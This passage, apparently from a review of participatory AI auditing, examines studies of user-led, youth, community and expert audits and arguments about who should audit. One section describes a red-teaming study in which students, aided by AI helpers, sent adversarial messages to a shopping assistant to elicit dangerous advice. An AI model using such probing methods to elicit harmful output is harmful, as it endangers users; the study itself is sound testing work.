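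Lam and colleagues could compare their participants' findings with earlier expert audits, but they did not give experts the same tool and the same half hour. The study therefore shows that users can add to what experts find, but it provides little evidence about which group finds more. The method also needs a dataset with individual ratings, which an outside group would have to obtain first if the company didn't help, even though AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* later presented the tool as open to everyone.

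### Auditing in a group

IndieLabel's users worked alone, while the Twitter users had the advantage of learning from each other. WeAudit, a platform published in 2025, tries to keep that shared learning in audits of software that generates images from text. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes its workflow as two loops. In the first, a user explores possible faults and inspects the images. In the second, users reflect on the harm, report it, discuss it and verify it. A user might ask for pictures of a nurse, see only women, write a report on who could be harmed, and have other users check whether they get the same result. People who are unsure how to start can look at worked examples and what others have tried.

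Forty-five user auditors tried WeAudit over three weeks, much longer than the other tests described here. They found subtle faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The ten industry practitioners who commented on the users' reports thought they were specific enough to act on and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations.

Those results are encouraging, but the study drew on students, who are easier to recruit than a cross-section of users and probably more used to writing reports. The practitioners also expressed interest without having to spend money on repairs or delay a product. The favourable summary in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* comes from a team that includes four of WeAudit's creators.

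### Teenagers, before and after a lesson

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, held a two-hour workshop in which they asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar. Breaking a system meant getting a result that they disagreed with or thought was incorrect or potentially harmful.

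The teenagers drew on what they knew. One who crocheted noticed that the stitches in generated pictures of clothes were not real stitches. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, noticed that the species was wrong. Several tried slang and jokes popular with people their age, expecting the AI to be out of date.

They then had a 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI and tried again for about half as long. The table shows what they asked about each time, with counts calculated from the percentages that Solyst and colleagues published.

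| Subject of the prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics, such as elections | 33 (28.9%) | 9 (14.1%) |
| Imaginary scenes | 23 (20.2%) | 9 (14.1%) |
| Checks of known facts | 19 (16.7%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| Open-ended exploration | 14 (12.3%) | 7 (10.9%) |
| Identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 13 (11.4%) | 31 (48.4%) |
| Trends among teenagers | 12 (10.5%) | 5 (7.8%) |
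| Total | 114 | 64 |

The teenagers' prompts about identity more than doubled in half the time. Harmful bias rose from 34.5% to 69.7% of the problems they identified, while misinformation fell from 40.0% to 22.7%.

Solyst and colleagues see this as evidence that the teenagers had begun to think about AI's effects on society as well as its technical faults. That may be right, but the lesson had used examples such as an image search for "secretary" that showed mostly white women, and the teenagers may have copied them. The study had no comparison group that practised for the same time without a lesson. Another drawback of the lesson was that checks of known facts almost disappeared afterwards. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that such guidance can narrow what young auditors look for, when much of their value lies in finding things that adults would not think of.

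Finally, the teenagers used a tool that showed the results of two prompts side by side, with questions about who could be harmed and how to improve the images. One teenager compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. The researchers agreed that there was harm in 19 of the 20 cases reported and found the reasoning compelling in 18. However, their own lesson and tool had shaped the reports, and outside experts might have been stricter. Fifteen of the 17 teenagers had some computing experience, so the group was not typical of people their age.

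### Auditing with an AI assistant

Users often run out of ideas or find writing reports tedious. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* tested whether AI could help with both. In February 2026, its 71 student auditors looked for faults in a shopping assistant that the researchers had built. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with three AI helpers for another 12, and about half started with the helpers.

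The first helper suggested messages to send. In one, the user told the shopping assistant that their mother couldn't afford her medication and asked which supplements she could take instead. The second helper read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. The third drafted the report. The student could accept, change or ignore anything the helpers produced.

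| | Alone | With AI helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that the students counted as exposing a failure | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The helpers seem to have made a large but uneven difference. Thirty students did better with them, six did worse, and 35 found nothing with or without them. As a group, the students had already tried every type of strategy without help, so the helpers spread ideas among them rather than introducing new types.

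It is much less certain that the students found three times as many real faults. They decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and in the assisted round an AI was telling them that it had seen one. The second helper flagged 275 of the 310 messages. The students kept its description of the type of failure for 264 of these, but they did not count at least 213 of the 264 as successes, so they apparently didn't think a failure had happened there. Independent judges who did not know which round each conversation came from could have settled the matter, and the researchers recommend using them in future studies.

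The students contributed most when they had their own ideas. Ten thought their own messages were more creative or effective than the AI's. In the same round, the AI's suggestions succeeded 19.1% of the time and the students' own messages 12.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined. But six said the suggestions anchored their thinking, and one of them had started writing in a similar style.

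The AI helpers displaced human judgement most in the writing of reports. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". If audits involve users for knowledge that an AI lacks, a report that no user has edited loses much of its value.

The sessions were short and mostly tested single messages instead of long conversations. The helpers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer helpers might suggest better attacks and raise fewer false alarms, which could make students even less inclined to question them.

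### What happens to users' reports inside companies

Even a good report is useful only if someone at the company reads it. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had tried to involve users in auditing. Eleven of them also helped to sketch an ideal report and two ways of organising an audit, one led by developers and one by users. All the interviewees were in the United States. They also all cared about the subject, and three did this work on their own initiative, so most companies probably do less to involve users.

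Practitioners valued users partly because their own colleagues had blind spots. One team had invented fictional users to try to see a recommendation system from other people's perspectives, and realised that a group of white employees could not work out Black artists' views that way. Complaints from real users also persuaded managers more than charts did.

But all 12 had trouble finding the right people. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or earlier users. An American company with few Asian employees struggled to find users from Japan and Korea to judge whether its label for the sea between the two countries was offensive. Another team found it hard to decide which combinations of identities mattered because the number of categories grew so quickly. Websites that supply paid online workers are a common alternative, but they may not be the most productive one, according to *Whose Knowledge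 Counts?* (2026), which describes auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai'i.

Recruiting more people at random is inefficient. Suppose one user in 50 has the background to recognise a particular fault. A random group of 17 has a 29% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.98¹⁷), and a group of 71 has only a 76% chance. An auditor who knows which community to ask could find that person much sooner. Companies often can't select people this way, because privacy law and internal rules limit what they may ask about race, health or religion. All 12 interviewees reported such difficulties.

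When users audit an AI system, the person who always disagrees may be the only one who noticed a problem. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company discards that person and takes the majority view. One interviewee imagined an "auditor number 39" who finds a sentence offensive when everyone else thinks it is fine, a fault that a majority vote would miss. Reading every dissenting report avoids this mistake but takes a lot of time when there are thousands, and some dissenters will have misunderstood the task.

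All 12 interviewees said they had to give managers clear figures to get anything done. One could offer only "a complex story" when developers asked what percentage of users were unhappy, and a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". The same person said the company would not pay for research with a neglected community until there was large-scale evidence of a problem, but there was no evidence because nobody had done the research.

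Four practitioners who examined the student auditors' reports in 2026 wanted to know what the students had tested without finding a fault. They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. Organised auditing has an advantage here, because an anecdote on social media rarely allows either.

Eight of the 12 people whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said their companies would pay more attention to some users than others, so opening an audit to everyone does not give everyone's report the same weight. One said that if a large group of researchers from a major institute and a single community college user both complained, the business team would put the researchers first.

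Six interviewees worried about publicity. One described users who had looked for the worst thing a company's models could produce and then turned it into a story on social media instead of reporting it. This interviewee said fear of such publicity was a main reason companies avoid letting users lead audits. Another thought the proposed user report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

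### Has any finding changed a product?

Some user audits have led to changes, and the clearest examples come from the least organised ones. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that audits started by users have led major technology companies to change their algorithms or stop using them, and lawmakers to propose new policies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of the same research, describes three cases in which users typically sent only one tweet each. In all three, the company or a government authority responded by auditing the algorithm. After users complained about its image-cropping algorithm, Twitter also offered rewards in 2021 to outsiders who could find harmful biases in it.

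Researchers study the cases that became famous, so these examples do not show how often a complaint works. Individual users may have reported many more faults in posts that nobody noticed.

The organised tests have no record of leading to product repairs. The WeAudit practitioners called the reports useful, and IndieLabel produces a report that a developer could act on, but neither result shows that anyone repaired a product. The students' shopping assistant was not a commercial product. When Solyst and colleagues asked the teenagers what companies should do with their reports, one predicted that companies would do nothing because "they just want money".

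Deng and colleagues report the best example from inside a company. A small firm was building a model to predict who would donate to its client. Its database was "full of rich white people", and the team spoke, without any special tool, to past donors from minority backgrounds whom the database had left out. The team then redefined the problem and changed its strategy for developing the models. This account comes from one interviewee and does not show whether the new models were fairer. The donors were also people the model made predictions about, not its users, so the case is better evidence about consulting decision subjects than about user audits.

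Publicity seems to be users' strongest means of getting a fault fixed, and it is also what companies fear most. A private reporting channel reduces the company's risk but leaves it free to ignore the report. Deng and colleagues suggest a deadline for repairs, like the 30 days in the pymetrics contract, after which users could publish the fault. Companies would have less to fear from a single user with few followers, so the scheme would probably work better if an organisation with a large audience published the reports of unrepaired faults.

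## Can people affected by automated decisions audit them?

Most of the users in the last section could try an AI system and see what it produced, but people rarely can when a system makes decisions about them. A patient may not know that a program has given her a risk score, and if she does, she sees only her own score.

Apple Card applicants posted on Twitter how Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had answered their applications. After a famous person's tweet drew attention to the issue, many users asked whether the bank approved women for less credit than men. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that the outcry eventually led New York's state government to audit the bank. The applicants had identified a possible harm, but they couldn't measure it from tweets, because measuring it requires the records of everyone who applied. Even with those records, someone would have to decide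 how large a difference in credit is acceptable between men and women with similar incomes and debts.

Naming a harm, measuring it and judging whether it is acceptable are separate abilities. There is fairly good evidence that people without AI expertise can name harms, but the evidence that they can measure them is poor. The evidence on whether they can judge which harms are acceptable is hard to interpret.

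### A hospital score and a test for children

The most direct study of this question is *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, which Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. It describes co-design workshops, in which people help design something they might later use. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, none with expertise in AI. They were potential end users of two health-related tools, or people whose lives the tools might affect.

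One tool, Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), estimates how likely a person is to need emergency hospital admission in the next year. NHS Scotland already uses it. The other, the School Attachment Monitor (SAM), is a prototype from the University of Glasgow. It analyses recordings of children aged 5 to 9 during a storytelling task, to help psychologists and psychiatrists identify children with an insecure bond with their caregivers.

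The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that participants looked for the possible effects of each tool, discussed how to measure them and suggested how software could support an audit. They wanted to know what the AI was for and who was running the audit, and they wanted affected people to be involved from the design stage onwards. Developers seldom involve outsiders that early. The teams that Kallina and colleagues surveyed mostly brought them in late, for prototype tests (42%) or usability tests (41%).

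The study is part of a British research project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), which began in May 2024 and is due to last 47 months. Seven universities are working with partners such as Public Health Scotland on methods and software for auditors who aren't AI specialists. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the project's workshops on SPARRA, held in late 2024. The team chose 12 of 96 applicants, aged 20 to 74, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. It paid them £40 for each two-hour session, and nine came to the last one. Some of these 12 may be among the 17 in the later paper.

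### Naming a possible harm

The SPARRA group identified possible harms fairly easily, though they did not always describe them precisely. Participants filled in a table of whom the score might affect and whether the effect would be good or bad. The facilitators condensed the bad effects into seven harms, and the participants rated each one for likelihood and impact. Most harms got similar ratings, but the risk that patients with few resources would get inaccurate scores, and therefore late diagnoses, clearly ranked first.

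Participants in the CHI study also named effects missing from current taxonomies, the lists researchers use to classify the risks and harms of AI. This is partly to be expected, since a general list can't include everything that might go wrong with a hospital score in Scotland. Finding harms that a tool's own developers had missed would be more telling. Eva Fringi, one of the two first authors, said participants sometimes raised issues the developers didn't seem to have considered, but this is her impression rather than a count.

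The researchers at first focused on risks and harms, but participants insisted on recording benefits too. This is important for a tool like SPARRA because withdrawing it could also hurt patients. PHAWM's audit method goes further and replaces the word "harm", considered too subjective, with "event". In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson ask auditors to list events and rate each for likelihood, size and whether it is good or bad. For example, if a high score prompts a nurse to phone patients, one patient might welcome the call and another might find it intrusive, but both could agree that it is an event worth recording.

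The clearest examples of knowledge an outside expert would lack come from Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu. All but one of the educators had used AI, and 15 used it in their teaching.

The researchers showed participants an AI-written maths problem about children picking pineapples. Participants called the reference to Hawai'i shallow, and offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the islands' colonisation. They would have preferred taro. One teacher had asked ChatGPT to organise the year's *moʻolelo*, or traditional stories, and noticed that it had confused the story in which Maui finds the Hawaiian islands with the one in which he gets the sun. Other teachers noticed phrases that nobody would use in a Hawaiian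 letter, and accounts of history that left out the perspective of Queen Liliʻuokalani.

An engineer from elsewhere could have full access to the model and still miss all of this. But the researchers had prepared the pineapple problem in advance with advice from local educators, so the study doesn't show that the participants would have found such a fault unaided, although half of them reported meeting bias in their own use of AI. The participating educators were also end users, and the study included none of their pupils, who might learn the wrong story.

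How well people audit a system is harder to judge when they have no particular connection to it. For *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 people through the research website Prolific. Participants first watched a three-minute video about bias in AI and had to pass a two-question quiz. A fictional social worker then showed them how he would audit a hiring program.

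Each participant read descriptions of up to three government AI systems, such as one that allocates housing funds or one that looks for fraud in immigration applications. They then answered questions about what the system might overlook, what its mistakes could lead to and which groups it might hurt. The exercise was closer to a short impact assessment than to an audit, because participants didn't test a working system.

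Jackson and colleagues had listed the groups at risk from each system, and they report that 81.5% of participants named at least one listed group. But the researchers had included socioeconomic status for ten of the twelve systems that participants rated, so someone who ticked that box every time without reading the descriptions would have matched the list in about 85% of cases.

On average, participants named 51.6% of the groups the researchers expected. They usually recognised risks related to race or national origin, but they missed age in more than half of the cases where the researchers thought it relevant, and parental status in about seven out of ten.

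People can only name a fault if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice it if they trust the system. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 21 people recruited on a university campus. Participants compared two search programs. One matched keywords and put few relevant results near the top for the query "famous doctor". The other used a neural network to interpret the query and ranked the results almost perfectly.

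Participants also examined a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. They named many ways search results could affect people, but their trust in the better program made them less critical, and they missed manipulations. Experts who saw only the same results might have missed them too. Participants asked to see the documents being searched and the logic of the ranking, and they wanted a way to challenge the results.

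### Measuring it

Participants in the CHI study found it daunting to decide how to measure the effects they had named. They responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of how other people had used measures. Fringi takes this as a sign that participants can give useful feedback on measures with enough support. But giving feedback on a measure is easier than devising one, and liking the prompts doesn't prove that the resulting measures were sound.

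Participants in the SPARRA workshops wanted to check whether patients with few resources got inaccurate scores, using income or employment status to identify those patients. But SPARRA doesn't use that information, and the data behind it doesn't include it, so the developers might have to collect more data before anyone could do the calculation. Finding this gap is still useful because it concerns the harm that participants considered most important.

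Even with the data, one of the measures the participants proposed could have misled them. It compared the average score of patients with few resources with that of everyone else, on the assumption that a fair tool would give both groups the same average. Suppose that 30 of every 100 poorer patients and 20 of every 100 other patients will need emergency admission next year. An accurate tool would give the two groups average scores of 30% and 20%, and it would fail the test. A tool that gave both groups an average of 20% would pass, although it would underestimate the risk to poorer patients by a third, which is the kind of error the participants feared. A better test compares the predicted admissions in each group with the actual ones.

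Most statisticians would see this mistake quickly, so it makes sense to divide the work. Participants could explain whose scores worry them and why, and a statistician could propose a measure. The participants could then test the measure on a made-up case like the one above to see whether it detects the harm they had in mind.

Cultural harms are harder to quantify. A program can count the maths problems that mention pineapples, but someone has to decide whether each mention is shallow or offensive. The educators in Hawai'i mostly asked for tools to help people inspect an AI's answers. They wanted to identify an answer's sources, see whether it gave a Western or a Native Hawaiian account of events, and have doubtful passages flagged. A list of web pages would not have been enough, because they wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge, and genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice.

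### Judging whether it is acceptable

Someone who knows how SPARRA works still has to judge how many missed patients are too many. Researchers have no correct answers to check these judgements against, so it is hard to say whether participants made them well.

Jackson and colleagues used their own judgement to score the possible harm from each system from 1 to 5, and treated these scores as the correct answers. They compared them with participants' ratings, on another five-point scale, of how risky a mistake would be. The table shows the systems that the researchers considered most and least serious.

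| System | Researchers' score for severity | Participants' average rating of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Finding sex differences in the side effects of opioids | 5 | 4.00 |
| Allocating housing programmes | 5 | 3.86 |
| Predicting university enrolment | 2 | 3.71 |
| Monitoring students' performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Managing renewable energy | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |

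Participants' ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points for each extra point of severity. This link is statistically significant, so people weren't answering at random, but it is weak. The expected rating is only 0.56 points higher for the most serious systems than for the least serious.

The researchers thought the system that evaluates teaching materials was the least harmful, but participants gave it the joint second-highest harm rating. Participants may have misjudged it, or they may have seen a danger in letting AI assess what children learn from, which the researchers had described as "low-risk content tagging". The teachers in Hawai'i would probably agree with the participants.

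Participants' general views about fairness were less settled than the headline figures suggest. Ninety percent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 73.6% rejected the idea that it should rely only on objective data. Yet 49.5% also agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals, without considering people's needs. At least about 39% must therefore have agreed with two nearly opposite statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may have been unsure what a "main goal" was. An auditor who asked a panel only one of these questions could easily misjudge the panel's values.

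Some participants consistently saw more risk than others, and such differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings. So two panels of five could reach different verdicts after reading the same description.

Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between the ratings and membership of a minority group. They infer that participatory audits should focus more on discussing how shared principles apply to a particular system and less on demographic representation. Their data on 107 people is too limited to support that conclusion, because it is compatible with no difference but also with minority participants having only about a quarter of the odds of giving a higher rating. The ratings are also weak evidence of who can recognise a particular harm. Someone from the mainland might give an AI teaching tool the same risk rating as a Hawaiian teacher would, but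 not recognise that the pineapples are a problem.

Everyone worked alone, so the study doesn't show what discussion would add either. Discussion might help people notice groups they had overlooked, or it might let the most confident speaker decide for the rest. Jackson and colleagues recommend that future studies have people audit in teams. They also acknowledge that Eric, who helps people with housing and employment problems, may have steered participants towards questions of social equality.

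Participants in the CHI study felt constrained by having to mark parts of a system as a pass or a fail, and asked for a third option for effects that fitted neither. A third option could make an audit more accurate, because a tool may help some patients and worry others. It could also let an organisation avoid an awkward conclusion, unless the auditor has to explain each unclear result and say what evidence would resolve it.

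Participants in an audit may reach a considered judgement that carries no authority. NHS England's *Algorithmic impact assessment* describes a procedure for teams that want access to health data for an AI project. The team first sets out scenarios of benefit and harm. Workshop participants question and judge these scenarios, and sometimes add others. The team then writes the workshop's findings into its own assessment, and a committee decides whether to grant access. The committee therefore receives the participants' judgements through the team whose project they criticised.

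### Who runs the audit?

PHAWM released free software for participatory audits in February 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

1. An "audit instigator", for example an organisation that has built an AI system or is thinking of buying one, describes the system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system or whom it affects.
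3. Each participant identifies good and bad effects, sets measures and criteria for them, and gives the system a pass or a fail.
4. The instigator collects the results and decides what to do about them.

Participants have more say here than in most of the audits in earlier sections, because they choose the standard as well as the harms. But the software, as the university described it, still grades systems as a pass or a fail, which participants in the workshops had found too restrictive. It is also unclear how to combine ten separate verdicts. If six patients pass a tool and the four who fail it are the only ones without a car to reach a clinic, a majority vote would be misleading.

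The instigator also controls who takes part and what happens after the audit. A hospital that wanted a favourable result could invite patients it expected to be friendly, so the audit could become audit-washing unless someone else selected the participants or published the results. The method behind the software allows for less cooperative conditions. O'Hara and colleagues present it as a diagram in which the auditors' steps depend on whether they can see all, some or none of a system's workings. They call it an early-stage framework that still needs testing in different fields.

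In Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, community members report a problem they have experienced, such as biased policing or an unfair loan refusal, and help choose which system to audit. Professional auditors then investigate it with them. They interview affected people and hold focus groups, analyse how the algorithm turns inputs into outputs, establish who built the system and who decides how to use it, and review the relevant regulations.

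The Eticas Foundation objects that end-user audits and companies' bounty contests shift most of the work onto individuals, who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. These schemes also exclude people with poor access to digital technology, who may be among those most at risk. The foundation's own approach leaves the technical analysis to professionals, which fits what happened in the SPARRA workshops. But its auditors still need evidence about the system, and a bank that has refused someone a loan has little reason to hand over its records.

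Taking part can also weaken a community's control over its knowledge. A teacher who tells an AI company that its model has confused two traditional stories may have to supply the correct versions, and the company could train its next model on them without giving anything in return. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* reports that many Indigenous communities want to keep ownership of such data and control over its use, a principle known as data sovereignty. An audit agreement could forbid the company to train on participants' contributions, but participants would need a way to check that it complied.

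The workshops in Scotland and Hawai'i show what people can suggest, and Jackson's study shows how they judge systems on paper. None of this is evidence that an audit with affected people protects anyone better than an audit without them. To find out, researchers could give two teams equal time and money to audit the same tools. One team would be made up of specialists, and the other would include people the tools make predictions about. For each tool, developers would act on one team's report, chosen at random, and the researchers would compare what happened to patients over the following year. For SPARRA, they would check whether its predictions had become more accurate for patients with few resources, so someone would first have to record who those patients are.

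## Should people without AI expertise have a part in audits?

People without AI expertise can name some of the harms an AI system might do, but that doesn't settle whether auditors should involve them. Delgado and colleagues distinguish instrumental reasons for participation (it leads to better results) from normative reasons (including the people a system affects is right in itself). If a hospital found that its audits caught just as many faults without patients, it would lose its instrumental reason for inviting them but might still have a normative one.

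People in this debate also tend to mix up three groups: people without AI expertise, people affected by a system, and people independent of the company that made it. A welfare recipient affected by a system may be a trained statistician, and a journalist who has no contract with the company may be a skilled programmer. The company's receptionist may know nothing about AI but depend on the company for a salary. An argument for including one of these groups may not support including the others.

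### Knowing what might go wrong

The most common argument for including people without AI expertise is that auditors mostly find the faults they look for, and people who live with a system think of some faults that specialists would not, so an audit without them will miss things. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about audits in the EU. It cites research suggesting that most expert methods test for statistical gaps between groups and can overlook, for instance, pictures that portray a marginalised community in a harmful way. A teacher quoted in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* saw at once that an AI-generated picture did not show a Hawaiian classroom, but thought "somebody in Kansas" might accept it.

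The best argument against including non-experts is that nobody has shown that their participation finds more problems than spending the same money on another specialist would. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a conference spent 30 minutes analysing four invented AI systems for harms to queer communities. The researchers did not run an ordinary audit of the same systems, so they say they cannot show that a community audit reveals harms a technical one would miss. All the participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so the study provides little evidence about people without one.

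This reply weakens the conclusion but not the premises, since a few good examples are enough to prove that affected people sometimes know things experts don't. Auditors have good reason to ask affected people what might go wrong, but much less reason to think that a large participatory audit is the best use of a limited budget. They also need to choose whom to ask. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* warns of a "veneer of equality" within communities, because teachers who had recently arrived from the mainland could not recognise all the harms that Native Hawaiian and long-settled teachers could.

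### A right to judge the risks you bear

The people who bear the risks of an AI system, or someone who answers to them, should decide how much risk is acceptable. This is not a technical question, and knowing how a system works does not entitle anyone to answer it for other people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) base a version of this argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave society to decide which to accept.

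In one of Starr's examples, one accident disables a single person for 365 days and another disables 365 people for one day each. An engineer can calculate that both add up to 365 days of disability. Many people would still think the first accident was worse, and no calculation can show whether they are right.

In practice, it is harder to separate specialists' advice from the decision itself. Starr also recommended an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people. A specialist who is the first to propose a limit may well influence the final one, even without making the decision.

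The best reply comes from Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, who favour participation but argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that exercises run by private bodies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Unlike officials in a democracy, who answer to citizens, twelve people in a workshop answer to nobody, and the people they supposedly speak for did not choose them.

That is a convincing objection to giving a small panel the power to bind everyone else. It is weaker where no democratic body has made the decision. Illinois legislators, for example, defined catastrophic risk but left each AI company to set its own limits. If participants have no say in those limits, the decision is left to the company and its auditor, and the public didn't choose either of them.

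### Making the audit more trusted

Hartmann and colleagues also argue that an audit that includes people with different interests is more legitimate than one run by a small group of professionals. People affected by an AI system may speak more openly to an outside auditor than to the company, and they are more likely to believe a result that people like them helped to reach. Auditors should include affected people, because an audit is of little use if nobody believes it.

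A bad audit can also win trust. Birhane and colleagues quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered". A company engaged in audit-washing therefore has an incentive to hold a well-publicised workshop. The argument from trust supports participation only if readers can see what the participants asked for and what the auditor did about it.

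### Researchers and civil society in EU audits

A company has less power over what an auditor says when the auditor has no contract to lose. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the market for expert audits may reward auditors who avoid challenging the status quo. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research said that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

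Hartmann and colleagues make this argument most fully, starting from a gap between two EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can get data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right, even for high-risk systems, most of which are assessed by their own providers. When they wrote in 2024, vetted researchers also had to belong to a research organisation, which could have excluded campaign groups and journalists.

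Hartmann and colleagues argue that official audits cannot fill this gap. Company staff and hired auditors have reasons to choose flattering measures. Written standards lag behind new technology, and companies learn to satisfy them without fixing the problem. They cite Wirecard, a German company whose business was a fraud. Several hired auditors examined the company without noticing the fraud, and journalists exposed it.

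Outsiders with very little access have also found serious faults in AI systems. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face recognition products through the interface customers use. Several of the products later became better at recognising Black women.

Hartmann and colleagues want outsiders without formal accreditation to be able to at least query high-risk AI systems. Vetted researchers, including campaign groups and investigative journalists, would get deeper access. Other proposals include public funding, legal protection for auditors and mandatory publication of audit results, with exceptions for real secrets.

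Hartmann and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that outsiders might leak secrets. Confidentiality clauses could prevent this, combined with legal protection for auditors who reveal something by accident. Outsiders might also try many measures and publish the one that looks worst. Hartmann and colleagues answer that other researchers could quickly check the result and that campaign groups would not want to damage their reputations. This seems optimistic, because an alarming result may win a campaign group new supporters, and other researchers can check it only if they have the same access. Requiring outsiders to publish their methods and every measure they tried would be a better safeguard.

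A larger limitation is that nearly all their examples involve skilled outsiders. Buolamwini and Gebru are computer scientists. The people who investigated Rotterdam's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud could examine the model's parameters and the goal of its training, which few welfare recipients would know how to do. The examples are also famous successes, so they do not show how often outside audits fail. They make a strong case for independence and access, but give little direct support to including people without expertise. A panel of job applicants picked by an employer would have neither independence nor access.

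### Lack of skill

Many tests require statistics, programming or laboratory knowledge, and a badly designed test can produce a false verdict. Participants in the Scottish workshop, for example, proposed a measure that would have failed an accurate hospital tool. People without the relevant training should therefore not run such tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to consider an assessor's qualifications when deciding the timing and depth of an assessment. Birhane and colleagues add that participants carry an "epistemic burden" because they must spend time learning enough about a system to question it.

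All this is true of running tests, but an audit involves other work too. A patient can say which errors would hurt her most without knowing how to calculate an error rate. Experts can also miss things. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* notes that no fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type into a generative AI system. That limit applies to a team of engineers as much as to a team of users.

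### Whom do participants represent?

An auditor can never invite everyone. Birhane and colleagues point out that the people left out are typically the worst off, such as those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. If a system also harms these people most, a participatory audit may miss the harms it was meant to find. Delgado and colleagues found that some design teams short of time and money used human or algorithmic stand-ins instead of involving stakeholders themselves.

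How much it matters that participants are representative depends on their task. For finding faults, variety matters more than a representative sample, because a single person may notice a real fault. Representativeness matters more when participants judge how much harm is acceptable, because a different panel might give a different answer. Choosing people by lottery, paying them and providing interpreters and childcare would help make a panel more representative. Using a language model to imitate a welfare recipient would not help, because it has no first-hand experience of problems to report.

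Expert auditors are not representative either. People don't usually expect them to be, but the same objection applies to them if they decide what is acceptable for everyone else.

### Unpaid, distressing or just for show

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" and give an example from urban planning. When cities require workshops before they approve a project, the experts may hold the workshops and ignore what people say. Similarly, a law that required only a workshop for AI audits might not give participants any influence over the audits.

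Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation is work. People already improve AI systems by labelling pictures and correcting errors, often without being paid or even knowing it. An audit could exploit participants in the same way if the company used their reports to improve a product and gave them nothing in return.

The work can also be unpleasant. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes the burden of inventing harmful content to test a system, which is usually worse than reviewing existing content. People from a group that the content attacks may find it especially distressing.

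Staff at AI companies share some of these worries. In interviews for *Going public* (2023), employees of commercial AI labs said they were concerned about exploiting people from marginalised groups, and two used the term "participation washing". Many had good intentions but faced obstacles that kept them from improving participation.

Communities can also lose control of what they contribute. Birhane and colleagues describe a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. The community then had to keep companies from getting the recordings. Although this project was not an audit, teachers who correct an AI company's version of their traditional stories face a similar risk.

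These are mostly objections to bad participation. Sloane and colleagues themselves recommend asking for consent, paying people, letting them refuse and building long-term partnerships. Auditors can also offer less distressing roles. One participant in the trial described in *WeAudit* (2025) preferred commenting on other people's reports to doing audits, and all the industry practitioners in the study thought such discussions added useful insights. To keep participation from being just for show, the auditor could publish each of the participants' recommendations with a response. If the auditor can't pay people or isn't free to act on what they say, it is better to hold no workshop and say so in the report.

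### Secrets, responsibility and cost
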